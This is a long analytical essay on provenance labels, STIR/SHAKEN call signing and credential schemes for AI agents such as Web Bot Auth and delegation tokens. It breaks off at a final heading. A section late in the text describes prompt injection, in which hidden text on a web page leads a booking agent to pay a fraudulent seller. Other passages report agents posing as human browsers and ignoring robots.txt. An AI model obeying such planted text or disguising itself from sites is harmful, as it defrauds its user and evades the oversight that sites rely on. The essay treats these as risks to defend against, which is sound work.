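Labelling some pictures as AI-made probably makes unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, and seeing labels on some pictures raised the perceived authenticity of the others by about 0.02. The rise was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI pictures, so it may partly reflect users correctly inferring which pictures were real, but the study was too small to be sure. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling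 AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this.

Labeling a text as AI-generated may hardly change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers attributed it at random to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Of the participants who saw an attribution, 92% believed it, but the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

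Explaining a labelling policy to people doesn't remove the added credibility that unlabelled items get when others carry warnings, according to research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Positive labels might remove it. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment on news headlines in which adding "Verified" labels alongside the warnings eliminated the effect. That would help against unlabelled fakes, but people would also trust honest items less if nobody had verified them.

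This loss can hurt honest publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real news photo or a matching AI image, and many took the real photo for AI. Among people who believed their picture was AI-made, demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photo was real. The experiment randomly assigned only the pictures, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to believe its picture was AI-made.

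### Honest senders who can't sign

A woman who uses a ten-year-old phone to film soldiers beating a protester probably can't attach a manifest to the video. WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people document abuses on video, has warned of a divide between media with provenance and media without it. If viewers come to expect credentials, the soldiers' commander can dismiss her video just by pointing out that it has none, a new form of the liar's dividend.

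A high average c makes her position worse. Suppose that 90% of honest videos carry credentials, but none from phones as old as hers do. For those phones c is 0, so a missing credential is no evidence against the video. But a viewer who starts at even odds and applies the general factor of 0.10 will be only 9% sure that it is honest. Young and colleagues want companies to keep authentic media without credentials from being discredited by continuing to research how to display provenance and by teaching the public about it, though neither measure would give the woman a credential.

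Photographs taken before signing cameras existed have no credential from the camera. An archive can now sign a scan of a 1968 photograph and state where the print came from, which is useful if recipients trust the archive. The signature would show that the archive vouches for the scan, but it wouldn't verify what the camera recorded. A family with a box of old prints doesn't have an archive's reputation, so its signature would be less useful to recipients.

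Phone customers rarely know whether their calls arrive signed, and calls from small carriers' customers are the least likely to. In *STIR/SHAKEN*, a talk on the system's privacy flaws, Brown and Grubbs conclude from 29 survey responses that small phone companies without cryptography expertise effectively have to hire someone else to sign calls. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an earlier proposal to require companies that show their customers an A attestation to also send them the caller's verified identity. Honest callers without an A could then stand out because only their numbers would appear.

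Deaf callers may fare worse than callers with no signature. Many use a relay service, in which an interpreter watches the caller's signing on video and speaks to the person at the other end. The relay company Convo fears that these calls will get a C, which counts against a caller more than a missing signature does in TransNexus's August data. Analytics software that learned from such data could penalise a deaf patient's call to her doctor because it resembles a robocall. The FCC's proposal treats relay providers as a special case.

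Regulators can protect some callers directly. American phone companies must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres, and they may block a call to 911 only if they know without doubt that it is unlawful. Rules like these need a list of protected callers, so they can't help a stranger who borrows a phone.

### What a signature gives away

Other honest senders could sign but have good reason not to. Brown and Grubbs point out that a PASSporT, the signed record of a call's numbers and time, is lasting cryptographic proof of who called whom. Strictly, it proves only what a phone company stated, but most people would accept that as proof of the call.

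Phone companies kept call records long before STIR/SHAKEN, but if a thief published them, anyone listed could say the thief had made them up. Strangers can check signed records without the phone company's help, which makes them more useful to a blackmailer. People have already authenticated leaked emails using the signatures that mail servers add. Those signatures also cover the text of the message, while a PASSporT covers only the details of the call. Those details can still be revealing if the number belongs to an abortion clinic, a suicide hotline or a journalist.

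Many companies also see these records. In the survey, 45% of respondents used an outside company to sign or check calls, and respondents kept PASSporTs in their logs for weeks or months. The out-of-band system, which carries signatures around older networks, sends copies to more databases. Adei and colleagues add that this system has no way to check whether a phone company's request for a record is appropriate, or to ensure that every copy is deleted when it expires.

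With media, the sender has more choice about what to include. Young and colleagues want lawmakers to treat privacy as a critical part of provenance rules. But leaving out personal details may reduce trust. In the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, most of the gain in trust came from labels with details such as the photographer, date and place, which a frightened witness would want to hide.

### Signing without leaving a trail

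Brown and Grubbs propose several remedies for phone calls. One is blind signing, which would let a phone company use an outside signing service without showing it the phone numbers. The simplest version uses the RSA signature method.

1. The phone company computes the PASSporT's digest, m, and picks a random number, r. It sends the service m × rᵉ, where e is part of the service's public key.
2. The service signs by raising this to its private power d, which gives mᵈ × r. It can't work out m, because it doesn't know r.
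3. The phone company divides by r and is left with mᵈ, an ordinary signature on the PASSporT.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number in the public key. Blind signing hides the call from the service, but the finished PASSporT remains as proof that the call took place.

Phone companies could make that proof expire by regularly replacing their signing keys and publishing the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old PASSporT, so a stolen one would prove nothing. This suits phone calls because the receiving company checks the signature within seconds. But investigators took over a week to trace the fake Biden calls, so companies would have to delay publishing the keys or report suspicious calls first. A thief could still defeat the scheme by having a stolen PASSporT timestamped while the key was secret.

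A more ambitious remedy is a signature that only the receiving phone company and the board that governs the certificates can verify. To anyone else, a genuine signature would look the same as a forged one. The caller could therefore deny the call in public, and the receiving company could still report fraud. But the signer would need the receiving company's public key, which can be hard to find today. Also, nobody has yet shown how to combine this kind of signature with blind signing. Brown and Grubbs favour expiring keys in the near term and these signatures later. They also suggest that the out-of-band databases file each PASSporT under a random label instead of the two phone numbers.

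Deniable signatures would be useless on a video of a war crime, which may have to convince a court ten years later. Media signatures need to let people hide some details and still prove the rest, and redaction is one way to do this. If the camera signs a list of separate digests, one for each statement about the video, an editor can delete the location and leave its digest in place. The signature still verifies, and recipients can see that something is missing. The camera has to mix a random value into each digest, because otherwise anyone could test likely locations until one matched.

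Redaction doesn't hide which camera signed. If a witness posts one video anonymously and another under her own name, the same certificate on both identifies her as the source. With an anonymous credential, the camera proves that it holds a valid certificate from its maker without revealing which one, and nobody can link two videos by their signatures. This makes revocation harder, because recipients can't look up a certificate they never see. Some designs have each camera prove, with every new signature, that it produced none of the known fakes on a published list. The computation grows with the list, so a cheap phone may be too slow.

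## Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent that spends its owner's money needs to prove more than a camera does, since a camera can prove where a video came from without naming the camera's owner. If a customer asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under $400, the airline may want to know which company runs the agent, which customer it is acting for, what that customer has allowed it to do, and which software it is. Knowing one of these tells the airline little about the others.

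| What the agent might prove | Scheme | What the airline has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator runs it | Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests | Knowing who controls the web address that publishes the signing key |
| Whom it acts for | The customer's identity token, linked to a signed delegation | The company that checked the customer's identity |
| What it may do | The limits written into the delegation | The customer's signature, and its own software to enforce the limits |
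| Which software it is | An ID for the agent | The word of whoever issued the ID |

Claims about an agent's software are the hardest to check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of a system, roughly one chat session. The ID could list safety tests, past incidents and any other instances that created this one. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and signatures can counter the first two attacks, and binding the ID to the agent's output can counter the third, but anyone relying on the ID still has to trust whoever wrote it.

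Even an accurate model name may not help much. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, points out in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their internet addresses or by their user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself. Anyone can copy the string. Addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent cloud servers and share addresses with other customers, and buying a dedicated block is expensive. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that agents sign their requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other people's websites, and Major works at Google.

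The table shows the sample request in their September draft.

| Part | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request | GET /path/to/resource | The page the agent wants |
| Host | (the website's name) | The site that receives the request |
| Signature-Agent | (a web address) | Where to find the agent's public key |
| Signed components | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The site's name and the address of the key |
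| created | 1700000000 | The time of signing (14 November 2023, 22:13:20 UTC) |
| expires | 1700011111 | Just over three hours later |
| keyid | ba3e64== | Which key to use |
| tag | web-bot-auth | What the signature is for |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself, shortened here to a placeholder |

A signed request works as follows.

1. The agent's operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file that normally sits at a fixed place on the operator's own website.
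2. The agent's software signs the listed components, together with the two times, the key's identifier and the tag, and attaches the result to its request.
3. The receiving website reads the address in the request and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. It picks out the key that matches the identifier, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. It applies whatever policy it has for that address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

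A company like Cloudflare can do the checking on behalf of the sites behind it.

In step 4, the website must look up the address and the key together. If it searched by key alone, a dishonest agent could sign with its own key while naming a respected company's address, and the website would attribute the request to that company. The company couldn't detect this, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

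When the directory is unreachable, Meunier and Major want websites to treat the request as "unverified" rather than invalid, and to keep using any copy of the directory they already have. Otherwise an operator whose server went down for an hour would lose its identity on every website at once.

The sample signature covers the website's name but not the page or the action. Anyone with a copy could attach it to a different request to the same site for the next three hours, for instance to submit a form instead of reading a page. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but a leaked log or a dishonest intermediary could expose it. Meunier and Major therefore advise also signing the action and the page for a narrower signature, and they recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. An agent that submits a form can also sign a digest of the form's contents. These extra components are all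 optional. A website can require a one-time value in each signature and reject repeats, but it then has to store every value it has seen.

The draft has no revocation mechanism, so an operator whose key is stolen can only remove it from the directory. Websites will keep accepting the key until their copies of the directory expire. The sample directory lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could sign new requests for up to a day after the operator removes the key.

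### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed those components. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request. An airline can infer who operates the agent if it knows that the address belongs to one of OpenAI's domains, but it learns almost nothing from an equally valid signature if the domain was registered last night.

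An operator can also abandon an address that websites have blocked and start again with another. The draft includes no measures against this because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them across visits. A signature from an unfamiliar address should therefore count as only weak evidence that an agent is honest. The signature becomes more useful as the website, or a company working for many websites, builds a history for that address.

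Meunier and Major also warn websites not to conclude anything from a missing signature, since most requests have none and the sender could be a person or a bot. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group excludes assigning reputations to bots, telling people apart from bots that don't take part, and authenticating the agent's user. The group had planned to submit its technical standards for approval by April 2026, so it is running late.

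### Permission from the customer

Delegation is a verifiable statement that a person or company has authorised an agent to do specified things. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a version that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let someone log in to one website with an account from another. The customer first logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a grant. The agent ends up with three tokens:

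- a user ID token, in which the identity provider vouches for the customer;
- an agent ID token, which describes the agent;
- a delegation token, which the customer signs and which refers to the other two.

The delegation token contains the limits of the customer's permission, its expiry time and, where needed, a place to check whether the customer has revoked it. An airline that trusts the identity provider can use the token to check that this customer gave this agent permission to buy a ticket.

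People usually state limits in ordinary language, which doesn't enforce them reliably. An agent might misread "don't touch anything sensitive", or instructions on a hostile web page might lead it to ignore the rule. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the customer's words into a precise rule, which the customer reviews and ordinary software enforces. In their example, a user lets an agent into one project's folders but not the financial folders. They think limiting which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach is more reliable than listing the tasks it may do, because tasks are open-ended. For the flight, the rule might allow one payment of up to $400 on one airline's site before Friday.

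Agents now often log in as a person instead of using their own credentials. The OpenID Foundation group reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in as partners of the firm to study possible acquisitions, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The records then attribute the agent's actions to the person. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes the same practice among consumers, where it is harder to stop because a shop has little control over which agent its customer uses. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easier.

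Both organisations also object to long-lived credentials. Members of the OpenID group found a working system whose agents used tokens valid for four months. They recommend tokens that last only minutes for most operations, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. They also want companies to be able to cancel an agent's access immediately without locking out the employee it works for, which is impossible if the two share a password.

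### Chains of agents

The customer's agent may hand the booking to a travel agent program, which hands the payment to another program, which contacts the airline. The airline may then see only the last program's name and have no record of the customer or the agents in between. Worse, each program might pass on all the access it has.

The remedy is to narrow the permission at every step. The customer's agent might have permission to read her calendar and spend $400. It could give the travel program only the dates and permission to spend the $400, and the travel program could let the payment program make one charge of $362. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, describes credentials that use cryptography to stop anyone further along the chain from expanding the permission. It also covers a way to revoke a single link in the chain. If two employees share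 a travel program and one of them leaves, the company can cancel the permission that employee gave the program while it keeps working for the other.

Some situations don't fit a chain. The OpenID group asks whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a chat channel whose twelve members have different access rights. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may do is safe but could make it nearly useless, while letting it do what any of them may do would leak information to the rest.

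Payment systems have a narrower problem, since they mainly need evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a "mandate", which covers the exact basket and price if she is present, or sets limits if she wants the agent to buy later without her. The shop and the bank can use the mandate as evidence if she disputes the charge. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth to show a shop that it is dealing with an agent Visa has approved. A single purchase could use both protocols, because Visa's mainly identifies the agent and Google's records what the customer allowed.

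### Anonymous agents and gatekeepers

If websites can identify every agent, they can discriminate against particular ones, such as a new search engine or a price-comparison service. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an agent prove it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is.

1. The operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks applicants against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
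2. On its first visit to a website, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without showing the endorsement itself.
3. The proof includes a value that stays the same if the agent tries again at that site within a set period. The site can therefore refuse a second registration, but can't link the agent to its visits elsewhere.
4. The site, or a service working for it, issues an anonymous credential good for a limited number of requests.

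The website learns that the agent passed the anchor's checks and stayed within its limit. It cannot keep a list of individual agents to admit or refuse, or audit what one agent did over time. If an agent behaves badly within its limit, the site's main remedy is to complain to the anchor or stop accepting all of that anchor's customers. A dishonest operator could also register several times if registration is cheap. Rescorla and Barnes present the design as early work that has not yet had significant security analysis.

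Anonymity makes more sense for an agent that reads pages than for one that buys a plane ticket, since the airline needs the passenger's name anyway. To avoid overload, a news site mostly needs to limit requests, and it can do that with anonymous credentials.

Either system could give a few network companies a great deal of power. In October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray) found that two companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, stood in front of 49% of the popular sites tested and accounted for 75% of the refusals that AI agents met. Cloudflare manually approves the services on its list of "verified" bots, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, but an operator still needs Cloudflare's approval if thousands of websites let Cloudflare decide which agents to admit.

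Anonymous credentials would only partly limit an anchor's power over agents. Rescorla and Barnes note that a large network company could act as its own anchor. With anonymous credentials, the company couldn't tell which of its registered agents was visiting a given site, but it could still refuse to register an agent, which would shut that agent out of every site that accepts no other anchor. Several independent anchors would reduce that power, but if websites don't accept the same ones, each additional anchor would mean more work for operators.

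Cloudflare has itself called for an open system of anonymous credentials, and the IETF group's charter includes an instruction to avoid creating bottlenecks. Most small websites also can't vet agents themselves and need someone to do it for them. I think the worry is still justified, because refusals are already concentrated and a signature standard doesn't change who decides which agents to refuse.

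### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and developers' replies, so an agent may do more than the index records.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Signs its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and internet addresses | 7 |
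| Uses a string like Chrome's and a home or local connection | 6 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

More companies have started signing since then. CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its bots in June. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* adds that Amazon's service for building agents signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel check OpenAI's signatures. Lumar still calls the practice "niche on the open web".

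These reports count companies rather than requests. Automated programs made 57.4% of requests for web content in early June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. That share includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot, and it doesn't show how many requests carried signatures.

Websites currently refuse AI agents more often when the agents identify themselves honestly. Chen and colleagues visited 4,705 popular sites with the same software under different names. Sites refused it 21% of the time when it called itself ChatGPT's agent and 0.5% of the time when it called itself Firefox. When it used the name of an invented research bot, 5.7% of sites refused it, so a large part of the gap came from using a name that websites recognised. In a smaller comparison on the same university connection, 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the software claimed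 to be Chrome.

Websites had some reason to distrust the software, since it was not ChatGPT's agent. To test a real agent, the researchers had Anthropic's own page-fetching tool request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14%, for instance because the site had asked bots to stay away. Websites blocked only 2%.

This is the best available evidence that agents benefit from proving their identity. But Anthropic's tool proved its identity with one of the company's published internet addresses rather than a signature, and it ran different software from the imitation. The test suggests that websites admit agents they can recognise, but it doesn't show whether a signature from a small operator with no reputation would work as well.

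Another drawback of being recognised is that a website can show an agent content its user would never see. Chen and colleagues found one major news publisher that sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, while ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler got the page without it. Such cases were rare, and only four sites addressed AI systems in text that was missing from the browser's copy. The researchers suggest that AI services also fetch pages as a browser and compare the two versions. That would reveal the added text, but it would require legitimate agents to present themselves as human users for some requests.

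### A recognised agent that a website doesn't want

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can shop for its user. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant" and doesn't have to obey robots.txt, the file a website's owner uses to ask bots to stay away.

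If Perplexity's Comet signed its requests, that would resolve Amazon's complaint about identification, but not whether a shop has to admit a customer's agent. The customer's delegation doesn't resolve that either, because she can only delegate permissions she has. Amazon could also use the signatures to block Comet accurately, which would give Perplexity a reason to stop signing. Web Bot Auth therefore gives websites the most control over operators that value their reputation or fear a lawsuit.

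A website's robots.txt file is also a poor guide to whether the site will serve an AI agent. Chen and colleagues found that 62% of sites whose robots.txt excluded an AI page-fetching tool served it anyway, and that 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt didn't exclude it. An operator who follows the file will therefore avoid many sites that would have served its tool.

### An agent steered by hostile text

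Language models can mistake text they are reading for instructions, so attackers hide commands in web pages, which is called prompt injection. Suppose the agent looking for a flight to Lisbon reads a travel blog with an invisible instruction to buy from a fraudulent ticket seller. If it obeys, its signature and the customer's delegation will still be valid, and neither the operator nor the customer will have lied.

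Limits on the delegation can still contain the damage. If the customer allowed payments only to one airline, the fraudulent seller gets nothing. If she allowed any seller up to $400, she could lose $400. Hidden text could also make the agent choose the wrong date with the permitted airline, and no spending limit would prevent that.

Tighter rules can depend on what an agent has already done. The access-control survey describes a system that records each session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read private files or send email, but not to send email after reading the files.

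Asking the customer to approve each step works for booking a single flight, but it works badly for an agent that takes hundreds of actions, because people start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks that send login requests to someone's phone until the person gives in and approves one.

### An agent that poses as a person

An agent that runs in its user's own browser has the same internet address and user-agent string (which identifies the browser) as the user, and often has access to the user's logged-in accounts. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise such agents, notes that websites can't use the address and user-agent string to tell them from people. Because some of these agents never identify themselves, the study judges voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against them.

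Websites that want to tell people from agents have to fall back on detection or ask visitors to prove that they are human. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents that can show a link to a verified person. This helps when people want their agents to be recognised. But someone can pass the check and then let an undeclared agent take over the session, much as employees already let agents use their passwords.

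### An AI caller on a properly signed line

A phone company can correctly sign an AI agent's calls at level A, because a STIR/SHAKEN signature doesn't cover the voice.

American law covers part of this gap. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them generally need consent before calling a mobile phone, and must state at the start of the message who is responsible for the call. A Supreme Court decision in June 2025 allows trial judges to interpret the act differently from the FCC.

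In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers using an AI-generated voice disclose this at the start, in addition to naming the business. The proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to talk. Since 2025, California has required a disclosure when a recorded message uses an AI-generated voice.

Like labels on AI images, a rule requiring AI callers to disclose that they are AI mainly affects people who intend to obey it. Phone companies could add a signed label to AI calls, but they sign calls before anyone speaks, so they would have to rely on the customer to tell them whether the caller is an AI.

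## What phone-call authentication teaches about credentials for AI agents

STIR/SHAKEN has had certificates, a trust list and a governing board for years, so designers of credentials for AI agents can study how those worked out. *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers* (Wendt, 2026) is the fullest comparison. It was a presentation to a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that oversees country codes. Wendt argues by analogy, so each lesson applies only if the cause of the problem on the phone network also exists among agents.

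Wendt helped build the system he draws on. According to his Somos staff profile, *Chris Wendt*, he co-wrote many of the STIR/SHAKEN specifications and helped set up the trust anchor for American call signatures. Somos administers toll-free numbers and the North American numbering plan and sells authentication services, so it could gain business if governments decided to administer agents' identities in a similar way.

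### Wendt's lessons

The table lists Wendt's main lessons.

| Lesson | On the phone network | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is not authorisation | Holding a number doesn't give anyone the right to sign calls | Holding a credential doesn't give an agent the right to act |
| Responsibility must trace to an accountable party | A signature leads to a regulated phone company | A credential should lead to a person or corporation |
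| The right of use must be explicit | A caller should be able to prove the right to use a number | An agent should carry permission that others can check |
| Issuance should be public | Public logs list the credentials issued | Audit logs record the identities that agents assert |
| Gaps open at borders | Only the United States and Canada have an arrangement for signing across their border | Several countries should share a governing authority from the start |

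The distinction between identity and authorisation applies to AI agents as it does to phone calls, but the web's engineers had already noticed it. The Web Bot Auth draft leaves out authorisation. Crawlbase, a web-crawling company, points out that a publisher can verify an agent's identity and still refuse it, charge it or send it a reduced page.

Tracing responsibility is harder for agents than for calls, because some company has to put every call on the phone network. No company has an equivalent role for Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block that runs on its user's own computer. Goose takes part in the signing programme that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes. If every copy of such an agent contained the developer's key, any user could extract it and sign as the developer. If users signed with their own keys, websites wouldn't recognise most of the signers.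 The developer could instead sign requests on its own servers, but it would be vouching for users it might know little about, much as Lingo did for Life's customers.

The phone industry is still working on a way to show explicitly who has the right to use a number. A phone company can give a call an A rating without any proof from the company that issued the number, which Commsrisk calls "a glaring hole" in the system Wendt helped create. To close it, *VESPER* (Wendt and Śliwa, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the phone numbers, the web domain of the company responsible for them, and the phone companies that may put that company's calls on the network. The proposal was still a draft when Wendt and Śliwa presented it at an IETF meeting in Vienna, and they had narrowed it considerably since their first version.

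Delegation tokens already offer agents something similar to phone-call authentication, but permission to act is harder to certify than the right to use a phone number. The company that issued a number can look up who holds it, while an agent's permission changes with each task and any shop it deals with must also agree.

Public logs of credentials are also more of a plan than a lesson from experience. IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025) describes recording phone credentials in logs that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. A bank could watch such a log and object if a stranger obtained a certificate for one of its numbers. Agent operators should be able to do the same, but a log of issued credentials doesn't show how anyone used them. A log that listed a credential for each customer's agent could also expose the customers. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets websites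 track that person.

### Whether a certificate without revocation is worthless

Wendt says that a certificate is only as meaningful as its holder's accountability, and that if nobody can revoke the certificate, "it is just a token". Cryptography can show which key signed a message, but somebody also has to be able to remove a signer who misbehaves. The Web Bot Auth draft has no revocation, so its keys don't meet Wendt's standard.

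The test is too strict for a website that keeps its own records. One of Meunier and Major's two aims is to let a website recognise an operator it has dealt with before. If an operator behaved badly last month, the site can refuse its signature without anyone revoking its credential. Wendt's objection is much stronger for an operator's first visit, when the site has no record of it. Short token lifetimes can also partly replace revocation, though a dishonest customer could keep getting new tokens.

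Wendt's point is incomplete, because the power to revoke helps only if somebody uses it and recipients check whether a credential has been revoked. STI-GA could expel phone companies for improper attestation but rarely did. Nikon revoked its camera certificates, but a widely used validator went on accepting them.

### Rules the phone industry left until later

STIR/SHAKEN's history also suggests defining attestation levels precisely before anyone uses them. SHAKEN let each phone company decide what counts as a right to a number, and the FCC did not propose to specify this until 2026, almost five years after signing became mandatory.

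Vague wording may not be the main cause of improper attestations, however. In its proposal, the FCC names a lack of specificity as the primary cause in one paragraph, then says in the next that the main driver is dishonest phone companies. A dishonest company would misapply a precise rule too, although the FCC could prove the violation more easily.

Web Bot Auth has no levels for anyone to inflate. Shops may eventually want a quick grade for unfamiliar agents, but a single letter would suit agents even less than it suits calls, because it would have to combine who operates the agent, whom it acts for and what it may do. Separate statements, each with its own test, would give the shop more information. Fixing the definitions early is risky, though, because they may address the wrong problems. In 2020 the FCC left the certificate system to the industry partly because it did not know what problems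 would arise, and people have even less experience with fraud by agents.

Companies paid by volume also shouldn't grade their own customers. Phone companies have this conflict of interest, and the authorities that issue their certificates may have it too. STI-GA has no conflict-of-interest policy for a certification authority that is also a phone company or shares an owner with one. FCC staff have heard that some authorities issue a disproportionate share of the certificates behind improper attestations, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

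For AI agents, the conflict depends on who signs the requests. When OpenAI signs requests from its own agent, it vouches only for itself and risks its own reputation. A platform that hosts other companies' agents is more like a phone company. According to Cloudflare, the team behind one such platform, Amazon's AgentCore, wants customers to sign their own requests so that websites can tell those customers apart. A site could then block one bad customer without blocking everyone on the platform.

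The same conflict could arise if the "anchors" that would vouch for anonymous agents charged a fee for each registration. Websites might stop trusting an anchor that admitted too many bad agents, but only after they had traced the trouble to it. An independent examiner would have less reason to be lenient, but somebody would have to pay for the examinations, and small operators would be least able to afford them.

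The body in charge must also have a duty to expel those who misuse their credentials. The FCC has asked whether worries about liability deter STI-GA from acting, and whether legal protection would help. The FCC itself has been much more active. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 companies have been removed from its database since January 2025. Phone companies must answer requests about suspicious calls within 24 hours, and eight were removed on 13 November for failing to answer them. Others were removed over deficient paperwork.

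Agents have no comparable overseer, and there are good reasons not to give one company the job. A phone company that loses its signing token can appeal to the FCC, though none has done so. An operator that Cloudflare drops from its list could lose access to many websites and would have no similar regulator to appeal to. Cloudflare has proposed registries, which are lists of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could compile one, and each website could choose which to trust. Having several registries would reduce the effect of being expelled from any one of them, even when the expulsion was deserved.

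Designers should also decide early how recipients will treat unsigned traffic. American phone companies had to start signing calls in 2021, but they could still accept unsigned ones. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating phone company had signed the call in only about 65% of tracebacks. The FCC now presumes that unsigned calls on internet-protocol networks are unlawful and proposes to make most phone companies block them, except for emergency calls.

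Websites can't copy that rule because an unsigned web request may come from a person using a browser, whereas an unsigned call on a modern network usually means that some company failed in its duty to sign. Meunier and Major's draft does let a website refuse a request and ask for a signature, so a shop could require signatures at a checkout meant for agents and leave the rest of its site open. Agents could still pose as people at the ordinary checkout, so the shop would have to offer them something in return for signing, such as faster service.

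Finally, signatures have to stay attached until they reach the recipient. The share of American calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. TransNexus, which collected these figures, partly blames routes over older networks. ACA International says scammers choose these routes to remove the signatures. In 2020 the FCC declined to ban phone companies from using an old route when a modern one was available, because it didn't want to interfere so early. It now proposes such a ban.

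Web signatures should survive better than phone-call signatures, because they travel inside the request and Meunier and Major tell intermediaries not to remove them. An intermediary can still break one by accident, for example by reordering parts of a web address that the signature covers. But no rule for intermediaries can stop an agent from leaving out its signature and posing as a browser. Regulators can press phone companies to replace the old equipment that loses signatures, but unsigned requests on the web also come from people using ordinary browsers.

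### How agents differ from phone companies

Phone companies must be listed in a government database, and their customers need numbers from a finite supply. A regulator can restrict access to those numbers, as the FCC did in the November vote that Phillips reported. But anyone can register a web domain for a few dollars and start an agent the same afternoon. Some expelled phone companies already return under new names, and agents' operators could do so more easily, so expulsion alone would probably deter them much less. Websites could treat unfamiliar domains with caution, but that would also burden honest newcomers.

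Agents can act as well as speak. A phone scammer has to persuade someone to send money, which gives the victim a chance to hang up, but an agent can place an order itself. A draft framework submitted to the IETF therefore covers which agent performed each action, whether it had authorisation, and whether others can independently check the evidence. A call's signature doesn't establish any of this for what happens after the call begins. Agents are easier to control than callers in one respect, because software can cap what an agent spends, while a phone company can't limit what a caller says.

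An agent's behaviour can change while its key stays the same. The operator may switch to a new model overnight, or hostile text may redirect the agent in the middle of a task, making its good record misleading within seconds. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* describes Kagenti, a system that ties an agent's identity to the software allowed to use it. This can stop another program from using the identity, but it can't stop the approved program from following instructions on a malicious web page. Phone companies have a milder version of this problem, because a company keeps its certificate as its customers come and go.

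Agents also cross borders by default, which makes it hard to assign them a jurisdiction. Wendt wants their credentials to indicate one, just as the country code at the start of a full international phone number indicates whose rules govern the number. But a customer in Brazil might use a Californian company's agent, running in an Irish data centre, to buy from a Japanese shop. The credential could name the operator's country, though a court there might have little power over the customer.

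Criminals can also get around such labels. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States, because criminals typically set up American phone companies. Once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects them to the scammer abroad. An agent's operator could similarly register a company in a respectable country. The label would be accurate, but it would help an investigator only if someone had checked who was behind the company.

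### The case for open and anonymous access

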